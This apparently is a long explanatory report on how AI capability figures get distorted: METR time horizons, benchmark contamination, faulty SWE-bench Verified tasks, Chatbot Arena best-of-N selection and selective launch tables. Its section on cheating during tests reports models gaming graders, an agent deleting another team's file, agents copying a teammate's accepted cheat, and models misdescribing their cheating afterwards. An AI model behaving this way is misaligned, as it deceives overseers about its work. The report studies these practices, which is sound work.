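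The doubling time is much more robust. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect it. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for one possible bias that could still affect the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and the chart would understate how fast horizons are growing.

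### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. METR says agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study. In later work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of scoring it automatically.

One such follow-up, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready for the projects to use, so the pass rate overstates how much finished work the model did. The usual problems were inadequate tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. Some of the code might have needed only a short clean-up, so a score of zero understates how much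 the model helped.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) had maintainers of such projects review AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half. That estimate accounts for the maintainers also rejecting some human-written fixes that their projects had once accepted. The agents could not revise their work in response to comments, as a human contributor normally would, so the study measures the value of a first draft better than it measures the limits of the models.

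METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other kinds of work, such as self-driving and operating a computer, often with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential trends there but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

The November 2026 update includes work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the update. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. These results are compatible with a time horizon of a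 working week on checkable software tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's AI use. Extending METR's chart with ECI scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and nine minutes. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

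The matched ratios are the fairer comparison, but they don't test METR's measurements directly, because the long horizons are extrapolated from a different index. The tasks also differ, and employees may hand over jobs that are vague or impossible, an objection Naam discusses. The company data are good evidence that software horizons greatly overstate how much everyday work a model can do reliably, but the exact ratios deserve little weight.

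### Does the method create the trend?

The best models fall near a straight line on METR's chart, which means exponential growth because the vertical axis is logarithmic. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's assumption of a logistic curve nearly guarantees this line, because under that assumption a new model that solves one more task will almost always land close to the trend.

The ten-task example partly supports this criticism. In the middle of the table, each extra pass multiplies the horizon by roughly the same amount, so if successive models add passes at a steady rate, the horizon grows exponentially. But the curve doesn't determine how quickly models add passes. Nguyen and Fithian note that the calculation doesn't use release dates, and they accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding. METR replies that an exponential fits models released between 2019 and March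 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. It also sees no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped trend would require.

*How to game the METR plot* also objects that developers are trying to improve at the kinds of task METR uses. Comparing trend lines can't resolve this objection. If companies concentrate their training on checkable software tasks, horizons can grow quickly there while other abilities lag. The similar trends in other domains are somewhat reassuring, but many of those figures also come from benchmarks that developers could target.

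Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how task difficulty rises with human time, and found that it hardly rises at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their curves also predict held-out results better than the standard ones do. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 50, so the leading models crossed most of this range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. It can't explain the growth since early 2025, because the best models' horizons have been well beyond 30 minutes.

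## Questions already seen and scores gained by cheating

A model can pass a task because its training data contained the question or its answer, which researchers call contamination, or because it cheated during the test. Benchmark scores and time horizons that include these passes make models look more capable than they are, though some corrections go too far and make models look less capable than they are.

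### How answers get into training data

Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages and code, so a benchmark posted online can easily end up in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. The training data may include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts, lessons and worked solutions that discuss the same problems. Developers also further train models on smaller sets of questions and answers, some of which resemble the test. A developer that cares mostly about its leaderboard position might add the test questions on purpose.

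The usual defence is to delete training documents that share long strings of words with the test, but this misses paraphrases and translations. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions, discussion threads and synthetic data can get through the filter and lead a model to the right answer.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested how much such near-copies affect scores. They searched the data used in the later stages of training Olmo 3 for items with the same content as a test question but different wording, and then trained Olmo 3 and Qwen models on near-copies. The models improved even on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, near-copies raised scores on these other questions about as much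 as exact copies did, or more. Training on questions that were merely similar had no such effect. A developer therefore can't rule out contamination by keeping half of a benchmark secret, because near-copies of the public half may raise scores on the secret half.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

The basic measurement of contamination is

gap = score on old questions − score on new questions of equal difficulty

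where "new" means that nobody had published the questions when the model was trained. Suppose a model scores 80% on 400 old questions and 72% on 400 new ones. The gap is 8 points with a standard error of 3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the model gets every leaked question right and 72% of the others, it must have seen about 29% of the old questions (0.29 × 100% + 0.71 × 72% = 80%).

This comparison is valid only if the two sets are equally hard. If the new questions are harder, a model that has seen none of the questions in either set could score 80% on the old ones and 72% on the new ones for that reason alone. If the new questions are easier by 8 points, the contaminated model will score 80% on both sets and seem uncontaminated.

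An older model, trained before either set was published, can serve as a control. If it scores 50% on the old questions and 44% on the new ones, the new ones are harder by 0.24 units on the logistic curve from earlier in the report, with α = 1. The newer model's 72% on the new questions then corresponds to about 77% on the old ones. Contamination accounts for only about 3 of the 8 points, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

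In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of new school arithmetic problems matched to the popular benchmark GSM8K. People solved both sets at similar rates. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little drop.

In other early work, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), cited in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), compared questions within each of two coding benchmarks. They found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the questions most like their training data and on those least like it. These gaps probably overstate contamination, because common kinds of question are both easier and more likely to resemble the training data. Comparing old questions with new ones can understate contamination, because a model trained on near-copies of the old questions may also do better on new ones in the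 same style, which shrinks the gap.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether a model can fix real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. Hidden tests check the fixes, as in SWE-Bench Pro. The projects had already fixed all of these problems, so the answers were public before the benchmark existed.

At first, OpenAI was more worried that SWE-bench made models look too weak. One task required a warning with the exact wording that project members had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three checking each one. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. It released 500 of the rest in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

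OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they would if OpenAI had removed impossible ones. In its launch post, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

SWE-bench Verified became a standard figure in launch announcements. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

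- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on one way of writing the solution, such as a function name that the instructions never mention.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the instructions left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If none of those 82 can be passed honestly and all the other tasks are sound, the highest score possible without cheating is about 84%, and the best models were already scoring close to that.

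OpenAI also found faults that pushed scores up. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the instructions didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which software version had introduced it.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Opus quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini recited details of a task's description and fix from its ID alone. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for such leaks.

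The two kinds of fault can partly cancel out. Imagine a model that passes 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones from memory. Without those 31 it would score 74%, so its published 80% is inflated. But it passed 369 of the 418 sound tasks, which is 88%, so the same 80% understates how often it succeeds on a fair task. (If it also remembered some of the sound tasks, 88% is too high.)

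OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It argued that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks and no longer showed meaningful improvement at real software work. The evidence that models had seen some tasks is strong, but the published results don't fully support OpenAI's conclusion about gains. OpenAI gave examples of recall without reporting how many tasks each model remembered or how much that raised the model's score. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI also didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't calculate a corrected score.

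Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI has also withdrawn its support for the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI and Anthropic had by then added footnotes about memorisation to their own coding scores but were still publishing the scores.

### Contamination in recent models

Researchers can look for memorised questions without writing new ones of equal difficulty. In one method, they hide an answer option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. The exact wording is often impossible to infer from the rest of the question, so a model that supplies it has probably seen the original. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result in which GPT-4 correctly filled in the hidden option for 57% of questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge.

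*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this method to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three correctly guessed hidden options substantially more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. They sometimes succeeded on the new questions too, perhaps because some sets of options follow a pattern (after 10, 20 and 30, 40 is an easy guess). The difference between the two success rates is therefore better evidence that the models had already seen the old questions than the rate on old questions alone, although older benchmarks may also have more predictable options.

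More direct evidence comes from base models, which have not had the training that turns them into assistants. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested for leaks across 20 benchmarks. Some base models reproduced complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving the leaked questions no credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

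Those lower scores are poor estimates of ability, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. In the earlier example, the model had seen 29% of the old questions but could have solved 72% without seeing any beforehand. Giving the leaked questions no credit would cut its score from 80% to 51%. Excluding them would give the correct 72%, if they were as hard as the rest.

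*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites research showing that contamination from training data affects some models more than others, and that it can inflate scores without changing how the models rank. It avoids the problem by comparing base models on how well they predict newly published text. Models that do this well also tend to score higher on knowledge, coding and mathematics benchmarks, but predicting text measures those skills less directly than a good exam does.

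### When contamination distorts the trend

If a model has seen a share c of the questions and answers all of those correctly, and its honest success rate is p, its published score is

c + (1 − c)p

The table uses this formula for two models released some years apart:

| | Honest score | Score if both saw 29% of the questions | Score if only the newer one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 50% | 30% |
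| Newer model | 72% | 80% | 80% |
| Apparent gain (points) | 42 | 30 | 50 |

When both models have seen the same share of a benchmark's questions, contamination raises both scores but makes progress look slower. The weaker model gains more because it would have failed more of the leaked questions. Progress looks faster than it is when exposure grows enough from one model to the next to outweigh this effect. This is likely soon after a benchmark's release, since earlier models could not have trained on its files. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes checking for this by looking for a rise in scores after a benchmark's release that other benchmarks don't share.

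When a benchmark is nearly saturated, a small change in exposure can matter a lot. The 31 suspicious passes by GPT-5.2 account for 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, about as much as the best score had gained in the previous six months. Contamination didn't necessarily produce that gain, because earlier models may have passed many of the same tasks from memory. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that most of the useful information in a nearly saturated benchmark comes from the few questions that are still both hard and unleaked. An average over all the questions can easily hide the results on those few.

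### Cheating during a test

A model can also cheat during a test, even if the questions were kept out of its training data. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes two ways this happens. The model may find the solution, for instance online or in files the tester left accessible, or it may satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task.

Cheating inflates scores much more on some tests than on others. In late 2025, CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports a far higher rate on GSO, a coding benchmark, where an AI judge classed 30% of models' solutions as cheats on average. The benchmark's own tests caught many of these cheats, but not all.

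*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. More capable models were not consistently more or less likely to try. AISI detected cheating with an AI monitor that can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff read the transcripts before publishing a capability result, and they know of no published score that was gained by cheating.

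In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon's was 8.0%. Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Small differences between models mean little because the confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate is 4.1%), but chance can't explain a spread this large.

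A rate of 62.8% describes how a model behaves in Gray Swan's own scenarios, not the share of its benchmark passes that are unearned. Some of the cheating has little to do with scores. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. A model that cheats in these scenarios might have few chances to cheat successfully on a well-guarded benchmark.

Cheating rates also depend on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no earlier submissions to look at, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

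### Scoring a cheat

Once testers find a cheat, they have to decide how to count it. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, honestly passes 50, honestly fails 30 and cheats on the other 20:

| Treatment of the 20 cheats | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Failures | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Missing data | 50 / 80 | 62.5% |

The agent's honest ability is between 50% and 70%, because nobody knows how many of the 20 tasks it cheated on it could have solved properly. Treating those tasks as missing assumes it would have passed them at the same rate as the other 80, which overstates its ability if agents cheat mostly when stuck on hard tasks. Testers could narrow the range by closing the loopholes and rerunning the 20 tasks. For readers who want to know how often the agent delivers honest work, 50% is already the right figure.

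METR (2026) had to make this choice with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold:

| Treatment of cheats | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

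Discarding the runs that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it was not a safe compromise. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but an estimate that relies on the trend can't be independent evidence that the trend continued.

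How testers count cheats can also create a false trend. Suppose the agent in the example has a successor that is no more capable but never cheats, and that solves 10 of the 20 disputed tasks. Its score is 60%. The successor appears 10 points better than the original agent if testers count cheats as failures, and 10 points worse if they count them as successes.

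## Testing many versions and publishing the best

A model's score can be too high even if the model has seen none of the questions and never cheats. Developers often finish training with several versions of a model that differ in small ways. If a developer tests all of them and publishes only the top result (best-of-N), that version will usually score lower if it is tested again.

The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023 and has since changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena. Visitors type in a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site converts these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each AI model a strength π. Model A beats model B with probability

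π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The score is based on the logarithm of the strength and is scaled like a chess rating. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of battles, and a 100-point lead means about 64%.

### Why the best score is too high

If 27 people each toss a fair coin 100 times, the luckiest will typically get about 60 heads. That person has no special skill and will probably get about 50 next time. Similarly, a developer that tests 27 equally good versions of a model and publishes the highest score is reporting a lucky result that overstates the model's ability.

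Suppose that N versions all have the same true score μ, and that each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The best score is below some value x only if all N scores are, so

P(best score ≤ x) = Φ((x − μ)/s)^N

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The expected best score is then μ + m(N)·s, with

m(N) = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

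where φ is the bell curve itself. The case of two versions doesn't need the integral. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them, and the gap averages 2s/√π, so the higher score exceeds μ by s/√π on average, or about 0.56s.

| Versions tested | 1 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.0 | 2.28 |
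| Expected excess if s is 10.5 points | 0 | 6 | 16 | 21 | 24 |

Chatbot Arena's error margins for a small model tested in March 2025 corresponded to a standard error, s, of about 10.5 points. With that s, testing 27 versions instead of one adds 21 points to the excess, but doubling the number to 54 adds only 3 more. The number of votes then matters more, because four times as many votes would halve s and therefore the excess.

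Selection can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model is equally good at ten kinds of puzzle, a critic who tests it on all ten and publishes only the worst result will understate its ability by about 1.54s.

### Luck and real improvement

Real versions are rarely all equally good, so some of the winner's lead is usually deserved. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of t, their measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²). On average, a share t²/(s² + t²) of the winner's excess is real and the rest is luck. For 27 versions and an s of 10.5 points:

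| Spread in true scores (t) | Expected excess of the best score | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| 10.5 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 21 | 47 | 38 | 9 |

The part of the excess that comes from luck disappears when the winning version is given a new test. The real part remains, and the public benefits from it if the developer releases that version. If the developer releases an average version instead, the published score is too high by the whole excess, which is 47 points in the bottom row.

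Even the real part of the gain is an improvement only in what the test measures. Arena voters may prefer a version for its friendly tone or neat lists, though it may be no better at programming.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combines data on 2 million battles with records of 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than rival models.

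To find out who was testing in private, the researchers took part in battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had trained them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Models can be wrong about their origins, so these counts are approximate. They found no private versions from academic groups.

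Singh and colleagues then tried the method themselves. They submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names, without telling the operators that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

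The 17-point gap between the identical copies must be luck. With a standard error of 10.5 points on each score, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so part of it is probably a real difference. A developer that published only 1097 would still overstate that version somewhat, because the higher of two noisy scores is more likely to have benefited from luck.

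Private testing also gives companies data. Companies that host their own models can keep every request the arena sends them, and Cohere collected 19.4% of the requests when it had three versions on the site and 5.9% when it had one. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Of the requests sent in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

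To see what such data is worth, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the arena. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena requests, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They also ran MMLU, the academic knowledge test from the previous section:

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
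|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, stayed flat or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the arena. That may be too strong, because MMLU would miss improvements in how clearly a model explains things or how well it follows instructions, and users would value both. But the experiment shows that a developer with plenty of arena data can raise its model's win rate on arena-style requests without teaching the model more facts.

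Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the official list of retired models had only 47 names. A retired model's score reflects the requests users made while it was active. Requests in Russian, for example, grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian and was retired early would now have too low a score. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the ranking.

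### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared near the top of the leaderboard. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports, without naming the company, that the model reached second place after 27 private tests. But the high-scoring version was not the one Meta had released for download. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the arena and promised to tighten their rules.

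In a later interview, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*).

Reporting scores from different versions of a model on different benchmarks produces a set of scores that no single version can match. Suppose one version scores 80% on conversation and 60% on programming, and another scores 65% and 75%. If the developer reports 80% and 75%, both numbers are correct, but a user has to choose one version and will get at most one of those scores. Repeating the tests wouldn't remove this overstatement, because it doesn't come from luck.

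### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the charge of favouritism. It says that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that large companies submitted more models because they built more. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The reply doesn't dispute that Meta tested 27 versions.

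LMArena also argues that the effect on scores is small. It estimates that a developer who tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points from luck, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* adds that choosing a version that really is better shouldn't count as bias, since helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

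This estimate is compatible with the experiment on identical copies. For 50 versions, m(N) is about 2.25, so a gain of 11 points implies an error s of about 5 points at 3,000 votes. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so at 1,000 votes s would be about 8.5 points and the gain from testing 27 versions about 17 points. The two Cohere copies had still wider error margins. Luck can therefore easily change a model's place in a crowded part of the ranking in its first weeks, but matters much less later.

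The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are weaker evidence, and they don't measure how much any company actually gained. The revised paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, although testing more versions should produce a larger gain. The larger figure may be left over from the original simulation, which LMArena criticised for using an arbitrary spread of scores. By the formula above, the versions' measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 points to produce the second.

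LMArena also objects that the identical copies had overlapping error margins. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because publishing the best of several scores exploits differences within those margins. Its objection to the training experiment is stronger. ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the doubled win rate there doesn't show how large the gain would be on the arena itself.

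The arena had also said that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison (2025) replied in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that a company could still test dozens of models, release the highest scorer and keep the other results private. He wanted each top entry to show how many versions the company had tested and what they scored. Singh and colleagues went further, proposing a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private versions, for example three at a time.

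### What the arena does now

The operators have changed how they label scores more than they have changed private testing. LMArena's May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) treated a score as "provisional" only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and only until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site introduced a "preliminary" label for every model tested anonymously before release.

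Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. Developers may still test multiple versions and receive the results privately. The preliminary label stays until the released model has "enough fresh votes", but Arena does not state a number. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard shortly before public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the entry if the two differ, which addresses the problem that arose with Llama 4.

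New votes remove more of the luck if Arena discards the old ones. If a score combines 1,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new votes, a third of the original luck remains, so an excess of 17 points would fall to about 6. Using only the new votes would remove all of the original luck. Arena did something similar for another reason in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on several leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month.

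The rules don't require anyone to publish how many versions they tested or how the rejected versions scored. Readers therefore can't estimate how much of a preliminary score is due to luck, and headlines about a new model usually appear while its score is still preliminary.

### How much hidden testing a lead can survive

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates the largest number of hidden versions for which a lead would remain statistically significant. An analyst can use this threshold to consider whether selection could explain a lead, even without knowing how many versions the developer tested.

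How much picking the best version inflates the published score depends on how similar the versions' errors are. On a fixed benchmark, all versions answer the same questions, so questions that happen to suit one version probably suit the others too. This shared luck raises every score together, and picking the best version doesn't add to it. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess from the earlier table is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen find that 27 related versions require the same safety margin as between five and 19 independent ones. On the arena, each version gets its own votes, so the errors are closer to independent.

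The correlation is hard to estimate even with full access to the models. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic. With all the questions pooled, the correlation was 0.90. For the average of the two benchmark scores, which such leaderboards use to rank models, it was only 0.46, because GSM8K has far fewer questions and accounted for 91% of the random error. It rose to 0.92 when they allowed for scores on questions in the same MMLU subject rising and falling together. For 27 versions, the expected excess would be about 1.5s with a correlation of 0.46 and 0.6s with 0.92.

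Yang and Chen then checked 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard, an older ranking of downloadable models, in which one developer's model ranked directly above another's. Only three of the leads were statistically significant before any correction for hidden versions, and the typical lead was about a sixth of its standard error. When they assumed 27 hidden versions, their main method supported none of the three leads, though a simpler correction supported one. The top model's lead could have remained statistically significant with up to 13 to 17 hidden versions under their basic assumptions, but with only up to eight under stricter ones.

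This doesn't imply that developers on that leaderboard tested 27 versions, a number Yang and Chen took from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena. Neighbouring models in a ranking are also the hardest to separate, and a model 50 places higher may well have a convincing lead. For most neighbouring pairs, chance alone is enough to make the order unreliable, so hidden selection matters mainly for the few leads that at first appear solid.

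### The file drawer

Research has a similar problem when studies that find nothing go unpublished. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the file drawer problem in 1979 and calculated how many unpublished studies with no effect on average would cancel out a published finding. For five studies that each report an effect of two standard errors, the number is about 32. Yang and Chen adapted his method.

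Estimates of how many unpublished studies it would take to overturn a finding can be too high. If researchers publish the lucky results and shelve the unlucky ones, the unpublished studies will average less than the true effect, so fewer of them would be needed.

An AI tool that makes workers 5% faster could be tested in many small trials, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If only results at least 1.96 standard errors above zero are published, about one trial in six qualifies, and the average published gain is 12.5%. With trials four times as large, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the average published gain falls to about 7%. A reader who compared early small trials with later large ones would wrongly conclude that the tool had become less useful.

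Leaving results unpublished can also make AI look weaker than it is. A researcher who finds that the best models fail a simple puzzle can publish a surprising result, but if the models solve it, there may be nothing to publish. Nobody knows how often such successes go unpublished, just as nobody knows how many failed product tests companies keep private.

### When hidden results distort the trend

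Publishing only the best version's score doesn't distort the trend if developers always test the same number of versions with the same random error, because every score is inflated by the same amount on average. The trend is distorted when the number of versions or the random error changes. A company that moves from testing one version to testing 27 gains about 21 points on the arena in a single generation, with no improvement in its models. Further increases in the number of versions add little, so the distortion is largest when the practice begins. If the arena later collects more votes per model before listing it, the random error shrinks and progress looks slower than it is.

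A chart of record scores can drift upwards even if every developer publishes everything, because the record is the highest of many noisy scores. If s is 10.5 points, the highest score among five equally good models will be about 12 points too high on average, and the highest among 20 will be about 20 points too high. Going from five leading models to 20 would therefore raise the record by about 8 points on average, even if the models were no better.

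Hiding results below the record doesn't distort a chart of record scores, but it does distort averages. Suppose that models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that developers switch from publishing every result to publishing only the better half. The published average rises by about 8 points even though the models haven't changed. Hidden failures also make progress look more dependable and cheaper than it is. If a company trains four large models and announces only the two that worked, outsiders see only successes and may underestimate both the cost of producing another success and the chance that the next model will disappoint.

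## How developers choose benchmarks, rivals and test settings

When a company announces a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model with its predecessor and a few competitors. The company decides which tests and rivals to include, how much computing power each model gets, and which prompts and scoring rules apply. These choices can make the table misleading even when every number in it is accurate.

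OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a table with 40 rows, of which six cover safety and honesty and 34 measure capability. At least one rival company's model appears in 26 of the capability rows, and Astra has the highest score in 20 of those 26.

Outside testers found less progress. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published the same day, gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. That matched OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was 5 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Vals AI, another independent tester, also found no major advance, according to LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's table does show Astra behind all three Claude models on the Intelligence Index, but only in one of its 34 rows.

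### Which tests and rivals appear

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the nine benchmarks in the index. Only two, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, have their own rows in OpenAI's table, and a third appears in a different version. Astra did worse than Sol on some of the missing benchmarks. The Next Web reports declines in banking support, scientific programming, long-context reasoning and a set of economically weighted tasks. Improvements on other tests offset these declines. For example, Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test was 51%, down from Sol's 92%.

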